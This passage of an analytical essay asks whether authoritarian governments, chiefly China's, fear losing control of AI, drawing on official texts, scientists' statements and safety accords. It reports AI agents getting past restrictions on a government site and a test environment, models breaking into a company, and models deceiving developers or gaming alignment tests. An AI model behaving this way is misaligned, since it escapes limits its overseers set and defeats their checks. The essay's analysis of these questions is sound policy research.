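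Anthropic's critics think its promises have weakened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list by one critic, Nathan Calvin, which includes the company dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were costly, but thinks the company had to take some of them for other reasons. Any ruler who pointed to his own sacrifices would face a similar doubt about whether he had made them by choice.

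Washington mostly asked companies to volunteer. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a White House accord in September that contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
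- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord covers controllability. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every dated commitment before any audit had taken place.

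Some companies have already given outsiders less access than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. California and the European Union, unlike the accord, do impose some binding duties on companies, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it assesses severe risks under both sets of rules.

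A ruler could have imposed all of this in a week, with penalties, but he would still have needed to know what to impose. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because their training taught them to game such tests. In the model's terms, nobody knows q. A ruler's laboratories start from the same ignorance, and their researchers also fear the ruler.

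American companies also hide failures or are slow to report them. TechSpot reports that Australian authorities learnt only in September that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. Still, reporters, senators and outside researchers found out about a series of such failures within months. If an authoritarian country reports no such failures, we can infer very little about how many it has had.

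### Parties, lone leaders and royal families

A ruling party can outlive its leaders, which gives its members a reason to care about dangers that may be decades away. Its leaders can also sometimes retire, as Khrushchev did with a pension and a country house after his colleagues removed him in 1964. And a leader who has to persuade a politburo may hear objections before he puts an AI system in charge of anything important. But a party's longer view doesn't ensure that its leaders get the information they need, since officials in the party-led Soviet Union kept the reactor flaws quiet. China's move towards personal rule under Xi may also weaken whatever advantage its party has.

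Russia under Vladimir Putin is closer to the personalist kind. A 2020 law gives former Russian presidents lifelong immunity, but a successor could repeal it, and the International Criminal Court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since March 2023. Putin also has strong reason to worry about armed subordinates who stop obeying, because he has faced the guardianship dilemma himself. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had armed and paid, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow before its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the mutiny.

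Putin may also be unusually badly informed. American and British officials said in March 2022 that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going. As his opponents, the officials had a motive to embarrass him, but the invasion plan relied on a quick Ukrainian collapse, which suggests that he had been hearing what he wanted to hear.

Putin's best-known concern about AI has been Russians' use of foreign systems, rather than whether AI can be controlled. In November 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. Russia trails far behind the United States and China in AI, partly because sanctions restrict its supply of chips, so Putin has had few chances to show whether he would give up an advanced system because he could not control it.

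A king who loses the throne to a relative may keep his life and much of his fortune. In Qatar, Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani deposed his father in 1995, let him come home in 2004, and handed power to his own son in 2013. But when a whole royal family falls, it can lose everything, as in Iraq in 1958, when soldiers shot the king and several of his relatives. Members of a royal family therefore share a strong interest in AI that no outsider can command, and each prince also has an interest in AI that his brothers and cousins can't turn against him.

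The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has announced more ambitious plans for AI in government than any other Gulf state. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven, announced in January 2025 that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on a plan to automate all its government processes by 2027. In June 2025 the federal prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member, providing analysis while ministers made the decisions.

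These plans count against the prediction that fear of losing control will slow automation. But the Emirates have special reasons to automate quickly. Citizens are a small minority of the population and foreigners do most of the work, so software could replace people whom the rulers have less reason to trust. Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. The ruling family therefore knows whom to hold responsible, but that doesn't make the software easier to control.

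The Emirates' plans are also less risky for the ruling family than they sound. If an AI system that issues building permits stops following instructions, the result is a scandal and delayed permits, but the family stays in power. A ruler can automate much of this work and still be very cautious about the few jobs in which disobedience could remove him from power. The Emirates would be a much stronger counterexample if the family put AI agents in charge of its own protection.

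## Reading Chinese official statements on AI control

China is the only authoritarian country whose AI companies come close to the leading American ones, so its leaders' statements are the natural place to look for the fear that Musk and Tegmark described. Those leaders often talk about controlling AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control. In November the Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

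Neither statement is easy to interpret. Officials in a one-party state repeat approved phrases as part of their job, and almost every government wants people to think it takes AI safety seriously.

### Who is speaking, and whether anyone has to act

Xi leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, and officials study his speeches for instructions. A minister also speaks for the leadership, but he has to promote his ministry and defend its budget too. A signed article in a Party journal shows only that the editors found the view acceptable, since its author can't give orders.

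Chinese official statements differ in authority and audience. The Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, adopts decisions that ministries must carry out. At study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior leaders, Xi tells officials what he wants from them. A speech to foreign guests binds nobody and is worded partly for how it will sound abroad.

Repetition helps show whether a phrase has become the official line. Party officials use fixed wordings, which they call *tifa* (提法), and copy the leader's wording down to the last character. If ministries and newspapers take up a new phrase, the leadership has probably approved it. If they ignore it, it was probably one writer's idea. But officials may repeat a phrase only because their careers depend on it, so repetition is poor evidence that anyone believes it.

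The most useful check on an official statement is whether instructions follow it, especially instructions that require sacrifices, because the statement alone may be weak evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Chinese leaders seriously worry about losing control of AI, and Xi then says that AI must be controllable. Suppose also that worried leaders would say this 95% of the time, and unworried leaders 80% of the time, because saying it requires no sacrifice and sounds responsible. By Bayes' rule, the statement multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the observer's estimate only from 40% to 44%.

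Suppose the leaders instead order companies to hold back a profitable product until it passes a shutdown test. If worried leaders would do this 50% of the time and unworried leaders 10% of the time, the odds that these leaders are worried rise fivefold, and the estimated probability goes from 40% to 77%.

Ten newspapers that repeat Xi's phrase add almost no evidence about his private views, because they would have repeated it whatever he thought. An observer who mistook them for ten independent pieces of evidence would reach a probability of 79%, higher than the costly order justified.

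### What the Chinese words mean

Chinese officials use several phrases for the four kinds of control described earlier: command over the AI system, control of content, independence from foreign suppliers, and prevention of misuse. English translations often make these phrases look alike.

| Phrase | Translation | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | safe and controllable | Any of the four, depending on context |
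| 自主可控 | self-reliant and controllable | Independence from foreign suppliers |
| 失控 | loss of control | Usually command over the AI system |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | Command over the AI system |
| 滥用恶用 | abuse and malicious use | Prevention of misuse |
| 政治安全 | political security, meaning the safety of Party rule | Control of content and prevention of misuse |

The first phrase, 安全可控, is the hardest to interpret. 安全 means both safety and security, so a translator's choice can turn a sentence about spies into one about accidents. Officials were also using the phrase before the present worry about AI, in rules that had nothing to do with computers disobeying people. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to make 75% of their information technology 安全可控 by 2019. Foreign suppliers complained that the rules were meant to push them out of the market, and the regulator suspended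 the rules in 2015.

The term 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") is much clearer. Officials use it for chips, operating systems and other technology that China wants to make for itself, and it doesn't refer to whether an AI system obeys.

失控 ("loss of control") is the closest Chinese term for the subject of this debate, but Chinese speakers also use it for skidding cars and runaway prices, and it doesn't specify who has lost control. When an official applies it to AI, the surrounding sentences show whether the official means a system that resists its operators or a technology that society has failed to regulate.

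### Xi's words from 2018 to 2026

Xi asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" at a Politburo study session in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, June 2026), a theory article in the Central Committee's newspaper, still quotes from that passage, in which Xi asks officials to study and prevent the potential risks of AI to protect the people's interests and national security. The phrase has lasted, but Xi can't have coined it in response to the AI agents of 2026.

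In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding diplomatic proposal addressed to all countries. Its Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), lists controllability alongside safety, reliability and fairness. It also asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a request made almost three years before Xi's speech in Shanghai. Another passage opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' politics and social systems. So the proposal covers both control over AI systems and protection of the Party from foreign influence.

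The decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024 has far more authority, because it is an order to the whole Party and state, with a deadline of 2029. One clause tells them to establish a system for supervising AI safety. RealClearWire (2025) carried an opinion article that cited the decision, which lists AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, as a sign that China might agree to an international ban on superintelligence without American threats. The clause is weak support for that conclusion, because it directly follows one on cybersecurity, in a passage on public safety, and doesn't mention systems that escape human command. Elsewhere the decision promotes AI as a strategic industry and calls for better management of generative AI as part of governing the internet.

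The Party went further in an official study guide to the decision, which said that AI must always be controllable. The guide is better evidence than a speech to foreigners because the Party wrote it for its own members, but it only explains an existing instruction.

Xi led a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and put applications first. In the Chinese account, Xi called for an AI hardware and software base that was 自主可控 (independent and controllable), and later for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. An English reader could easily take these for the same demand, but Xi made the first in response to American restrictions on chip sales.

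On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, describes the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch its model of AI development to other countries. The speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"; Xi, 2026), made four proposals, the first on open innovation and the second on control. In the second, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and ensure that AI would "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times's translation).

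Near the end, Xi added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures for preventing loss of control (失控). The CAC had used the same phrase for a principle in its safety framework ten months earlier. Xi's use of the regulator's phrase is probably the strongest sign in the speech that the idea is gaining acceptance.

The same speech gives readers plenty of reason to suspect diplomatic motives. In the English version that the Oman Observer printed, Xi goes straight from human control to opposing the "overstretching" of national security and the placing of one country's security above that of others, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and celebrated the opening of a new World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai.

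Two days later, Xinhua published a commentary on how to understand him, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). It says that making AI safe and controllable doesn't mean shackling its development. It mentions the danger of AI running out of control and harming human welfare, but its examples of neglected risks are biased algorithms, people seeing only what they already like, and the abuse of personal data. These are real problems, but they arise in systems that do exactly what their operators want.

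Some rules do match the official statements. Zou (2026), a legal scholar, describes in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* an amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its new AI provision, the state is to support research, data and computing power, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for network operators whose failures have especially serious consequences. Zou's main examples of the dangers are faked faces and voices, which are forms of misuse. A court or regulator could apply the law to a disobedient AI agent, but Zou doesn't have that case in mind.

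### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, which also investigates spying and subversion at home. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Only days earlier, three researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, though Chen may have finished writing before then. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) presents the essay as a call to carry out the national security part of China's new five-year plan.

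JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, reproduces his risks in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find and exploit software flaws on an industrial scale.
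3. Espionage. Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users give secrets away by typing them into foreign products.
4. Technological monopoly. Some countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions create bias and leave it unclear who is responsible.
6. War. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as proof that AI has become a key actor on the battlefield.

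The list doesn't include an AI system escaping its operators. The closest item is a remark under espionage that an outsider could remotely take over the device permissions of open-source AI agents, such as one nicknamed "lobster". In that case, the agent would still be under someone's control. Catherine Thorbecke also notes in The Straits Times that Chen never mentions human extinction.

The Chinese original is worth checking because the English versions give different impressions. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the state media summary for foreigners, names neither American model, referring only to "some countries and organizations", so someone who read only that summary wouldn't know that Chen had named any American product. The Reuters report carried by The Straits Times led with those models, and someone who read only that report could think that American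 AI was Chen's greatest worry, although the Chinese text puts the danger to Party rule first and the American models second.

Chen's remedies fit his list. According to China Daily, he wants stronger security reviews, specific laws on AI, a national platform for monitoring risks, and more research into basic AI technology, including chips. The monitoring platform might also detect an AI agent that disobeys instructions, if it were designed to. He doesn't want AI development to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

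Chen writes about spies partly because his job is to catch them, and his essay doesn't prove that the whole leadership ranks the risks as he does. But his ministry exists to keep the Party in power, which is the motive the self-interest argument depends on. If Chinese leaders widely feared being overthrown by an AI, he would be one of the people most likely to say so. Instead, he expressed fear of people who use AI against the Party. That fear gives him a reason to censor models and catch up with the United States, but only an indirect reason to make AI agents easier to stop.

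### Two warnings from Qiushi

Officials read *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theory journal, to learn how the Party wants them to think about a subject. The journal published much stronger language than Chen's.

Three days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company, the journal's website published a commentary under the name Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong (2026) compares the models to an exam candidate who breaks out of the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong explains that such a system needs no malice, since a capable agent pursuing one goal will try to remove whatever is in its way. Checking each sentence isn't enough, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small, harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined.

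Zhong argues that the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and that the OpenAI incident proves this can send AI out of control. He criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation, but he doesn't criticise Chinese policy. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, so market-led policy can't fully explain such incidents. Zhong advises developers to set clear limits on what agents may decide and to keep records that let people trace what the agents did. He also insists that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer.

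The better-known text appeared in the printed journal on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name. Party publications often use one for articles by a group of writers. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), lists dangers that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Then comes the sentence that attracted attention abroad. It makes three claims, with different degrees of confidence:

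- Frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint. Qing states this as a fact.
- During an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect.
- Major risks that threaten human survival may even appear.

Qing presents all this as "even more alarming" than the preceding dangers, so the passage is meant to be taken seriously. It can only refer to AI that acts outside human command, since it mentions no censor, chip supplier or criminal. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That seems right. Xi has more authority but has used milder words, and the CAC's frameworks, which describe AI seizing power in more detail, have lower political standing.

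Still, the warning is one sentence in an essay of several thousand characters. Qing gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and to American export controls and exclusive "clubs". Qing uses the warning to argue that no country can manage such risks alone and all must therefore cooperate.

Qing's recommendations are much milder than the warning about human survival. He repeats Xi's line about human control, asks for shared tools to detect risks and trace software flaws, and wants governments to draw red lines while leaving industry room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust one another, he would start cooperation with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. He never calls for slower development, a limit on training or a pause.

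### The Global Times and the call for a slowdown

Coverage in the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, shows that Chinese media can accept that AI is dangerous while rejecting a proposed remedy. On 10 September the paper reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings without ridicule. The article's opening, which appears in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), tells readers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity and that it is advancing faster than expected. Within days the paper attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown, dismissing it as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*.

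The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic's chief executive was asking for a slower pace while his company was among the leaders, and a slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit it. The *Global Times* is also a weak guide to policy, since its business depends on combative nationalism and it often goes further than diplomats do. But its objection to slowing down is consistent with the rest of these texts. Xi wants AI to be like a horse that runs both fast and steadily, Xinhua rules out shackling AI, and Zhong rules out refusing it.

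### Concern, bargaining or one journal's view

The November essay may show that Party leaders have become worried about losing control of AI. Qing wrote it in Chinese, in a journal that Party officials study, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to alarm its own officials. The theme also appeared in regulators' documents from 2024 onwards, well before OpenAI's escapes made it a popular topic. The list of remedies counts against this reading, because a writer who thought that models were already escaping human control would hardly put climate warnings ahead of that problem. Qing could reply that, given the distrust, there is no better place to start.

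On another reading, the warning is a bargaining position. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more generally in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What Is Artificial Intelligence's Greatest Risk?") that defining AI risk has become a field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the account that suits their interests (Dong, 2025). China wants chips, a larger role in writing the rules, and the support of developing countries, and warning of a danger that no country can handle alone helps it argue for all three. However, if Beijing were mainly trying to hold back American laboratories, it would have had good reason to join the call for a slowdown, and it did not join.

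On the most cautious reading, Qing's sentence is the view of one journal, or of one group of writers there. It isn't binding, and Xi hasn't repeated it. People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) returned to the subject two weeks later, on 1 December, and opened with Xi's July phrase about keeping AI safe and controllable. But the editors of the Central Committee's journal wouldn't print a claim about human extinction that the leadership considered forbidden or ridiculous. Together with Zhong's commentary and the CAC's frameworks, Qing's essay shows at least that an ambitious official can now take loss of control seriously in public without risking his career.

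These readings can all be partly true, since a government can use a real worry as leverage in negotiations. The evidence best fits a leadership that regards loss of control as a possible danger and has allowed its officials to discuss it, but hasn't decided to slow AI development at all because of it. This is more concern than a sceptic would have expected in 2023, though it falls well short of Tegmark's claim that the Party has reason not to build AGI at all.

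The official texts also contain no suggestion that a disobedient AI could remove the Party from power, although the self-interest argument depends on leaders believing this. Xi, Zhong and Qing describe loss of control as a problem for humanity, while Chen attributes threats to the Party to hostile people. They may well believe it and not say so, because a ruling party has good reason not to publish the idea that its own AI systems could overthrow it. Public statements are therefore a poor test of whether, or how strongly, Chinese leaders hold this fear.

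## Weighing what Chinese scientists and company leaders say

Several Chinese scientists publicly warned about uncontrollable AI before their leaders did, and some of them advise the government. If Party leaders have privately come to fear AI that stops obeying them, these scientists probably helped persuade them. But the scientists work under censorship, so readers have to judge whether each statement shows what they think or only what the Party allows.

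### Personal views and permitted ones

A scientist is more likely to be giving his own opinion if he held it before officials did, or if he goes further than they do. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no way to protect themselves from a system that exploits human weaknesses. This was three months before Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative. Zeng made nearly the same argument at a forum in Beijing in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He added that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let one make their decisions.

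Official wording doesn't always mean an official opinion. Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026 posed several questions about AI, which 央视网's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) publicised. A provincial Party journal then had scholars answer them in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026). Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, took the question of how people should live with machines that think, and his answer appears to be his own. He argues that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds and learns from a world still full of deceit and war, so people must first learn to treat one another decently.

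*People's Daily* published an interview with Zeng about superintelligence on 9 January 2026. In October, the website of *China Youth Daily* reprinted *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), in which the AI safety advocate Nicolas Miailhe discusses a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity. So Chinese editors were printing such warnings before *Qiushi* did in November.

### Which experts reach the leadership

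Sheehan (2024) says in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese academics have more influence on AI policy than American academics do. They fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives dominate the debate in the United States. But a seat on a committee, or even a lecture to the Politburo, does not show that leaders accepted an academic's advice.

Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, lectured the Politburo at its study session on AI in October 2018. In 2021 he co-authored a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. This doesn't show that the Politburo heard about the danger from him, since the paper came almost three years after the lecture and he described AGI as a distant possibility in July 2024.

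The evidence for Xue Lan's influence is better. Xue, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, chaired the expert committee that advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. In September 2021 the committee published a set of ethical norms, one of which was to keep AI always under human control. The committee may not have invented that phrase, but it put it into a government document before Xi used it in his 2023 initiative.

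Experts can also influence the people who draft technical standards. Fan Kefeng, of the state institute for electronics standards, is one of the advisers on *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on the risks of superintelligence. At least one person at the institute therefore knows the report's argument, though that doesn't mean any standard reflects it.

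### What Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Xue want

China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries excerpts from Zeng's January interview in English. He calls AGI a tool but regards superintelligence as closer to a living being, whose thoughts people could not follow and would find hard to control. He says even a small difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. Developers now teach models human values largely by rewarding the answers people prefer, and Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He wants developers to keep safety guardrails even if they make a model less capable, and thinks it "better to slow down a bit" than to risk irreversible harm.

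That advice went further than the official line, which rejects slower development. By November 2026 Zeng sounded closer to the official line. He told Guangming Online (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅*, that research had shown a model could be very safe without any real loss of ability, and that safety institutions exist to promote sound development. He may believe the newer research, or he may have adapted his message to a state-backed conference. He also proposed that countries notify one another of serious safety incidents, so that each can build protections without first suffering the same failure.

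Zeng hopes that superintelligence will develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, because he thinks rules imposed from outside will not be enough. This long-term solution would not appeal to most rulers, since an AI with a conscience might refuse to help a government crush a protest, as the Romanian army eventually refused in 1989. Someone whose main aim was to keep the Party in command would be unlikely to recommend building such an AI.

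Andrew Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. In October 2023 Yao and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in writing a paper in which they warned that unchecked AI could cause mass death or human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

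Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. In October 2025 he and Yao signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Chinese leaders have never endorsed anything so strict, so the two men were not repeating an official position.

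Yao, Zhang and Xue also sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), alongside Max Tegmark. Its principles call for controllability in the strict sense, through human oversight and interruptibility (people can stop a system while it is working). But the contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their institutions or governments.

### What Chinese and Western scientists signed together

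Yao, Zhang, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Under these, no system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
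- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

In Venice that September, the participants dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* names loss of human control and malicious use as dangers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. This arrangement has a gap in an authoritarian country, because the ruler's officials would inspect the companies but nobody independent would inspect the systems that the ruler's police and army use.

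The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on AI systems that might become more intelligent than people. *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025) reports that the signatories, who included Yao and Hinton, pointed to evidence that existing models deceive their developers. They inferred that more capable models might escape human control, or that criminals might use them. To keep such systems aligned and under human control, they wanted developers to give safety assurances before deployment, countries to agree on red lines that others could verify, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has ties to the state, co-hosted the meeting, so at least part of the state was willing to be associated with it.

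In April 2026 the group met in London and shifted its focus to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the group's warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It mentions loss of control only as one of the challenges ahead. The new emphasis is closer to the Chinese security minister's worries, but it can be explained without politics, because AI models had become much better at hacking.

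### Companies that want AI to train itself

One signatory of the Beijing red lines was Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai. In September 2026 Zhipu announced a share and bond sale to raise about HK$39.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) after costs. About 60% of the money is for its next model, a system it calls "fully self-training", and computing infrastructure, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*.

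Zhipu plans to train each model in an environment that the previous one built. Models will generate and check much of the training data, while people inspect samples of it. AI agents will turn real work into training tasks and write the programs that check the answers. The model will also help improve the software it runs on.

凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced that one of the company's models had spent two weeks optimising the system that serves it to users, tripling the work the system could handle. Tang Jie called this the smallest loop of self-improvement but added that full self-improvement was still far off. People still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change.

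On that description, Zhipu has kept to the Beijing red line, because people approve the important changes and help to make them. But that approval may mean less as its models take over more of the work. An engineer who samples a small share of the data and signs off on changes he only partly understands has still given explicit approval. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang Jie considers self-improvement both a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight.

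Tencent is another example besides Zhipu. jacquesthibs quotes its chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea", and suspects that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offers a possible reason in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*. She finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

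Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. If he is right, the laboratories want controllable AI but expect their rivals to pay for much of the research. That would make them likely to adopt American safety methods, but it would also be evidence against the prediction that fear of losing control will make China invest heavily in its own.

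### Sceptics, and researchers who rarely speak in public

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan, reports in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (Yang, 2026) that some of his colleagues dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Yang disagrees because he thinks this view distracts from serious questions about what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

Jiang Yuhao's objection to American AI hype is about productivity rather than extinction. When Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", Jiang argued that the new name hid AI's weak gains outside the technology industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He also thinks that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with what AI agents were doing by then. The *Global Times* came closer to treating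 safety warnings as a way to hold China back when it attacked Anthropic's proposed slowdown.

A few famous professors may not represent the thousands of people who build Chinese models. Surveys can help. In one of the best-known, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. But these figures cover all of Asia, are ten years old, and don't show whether Chinese researchers feared losing control.

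### Humanity's interest or the ruler's

Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Xue warn publicly about AI harming humanity through extinction, mass death or deception, rather than about AI overthrowing the Communist Party. Censorship could explain their silence about the Party, but not their proposals. A ban on superintelligence, slower development and machines with a conscience would all protect humanity, but they would also somewhat hinder a ruler who wants the most powerful AI to obey him.

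The state has other priorities. The June 2026 theory article in People's Daily calls AI a key variable in national security. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI partly to an authoritarian state's need to control a vast and rapidly changing society. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An official who believes this can adopt the scientists' language about human control without accepting their case for slowing down.

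The difference in motive matters little for some safety work. A scientist who fears extinction and a minister who fears disorder both want to be able to stop a runaway AI agent and detect deceptive model outputs. But only the scientist has a reason to want limits on the minister's own systems, or foreign inspectors to verify those limits. Foreign negotiators who assume the government shares Yao's or Zeng's views will therefore expect it to accept more limits and inspection than it will.

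The scientists may also argue differently in private. An adviser who wanted Xi to take loss of control seriously would be sensible to tell him that it threatens his power, as Musk says he told Chinese leaders in 2023. Such a conversation would probably leave no public record.

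## Checking for rules, money and restraint

Private advice may leave no public record, but a government that acted on it would change what it requires, pays for and forbids. If the self-interest argument is right, China should be paying to make AI controllable and keeping it out of work where a disobedient system could hurt the Party.

### Three safety frameworks

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, has published China's most detailed official texts on loss of control. It has released an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024.

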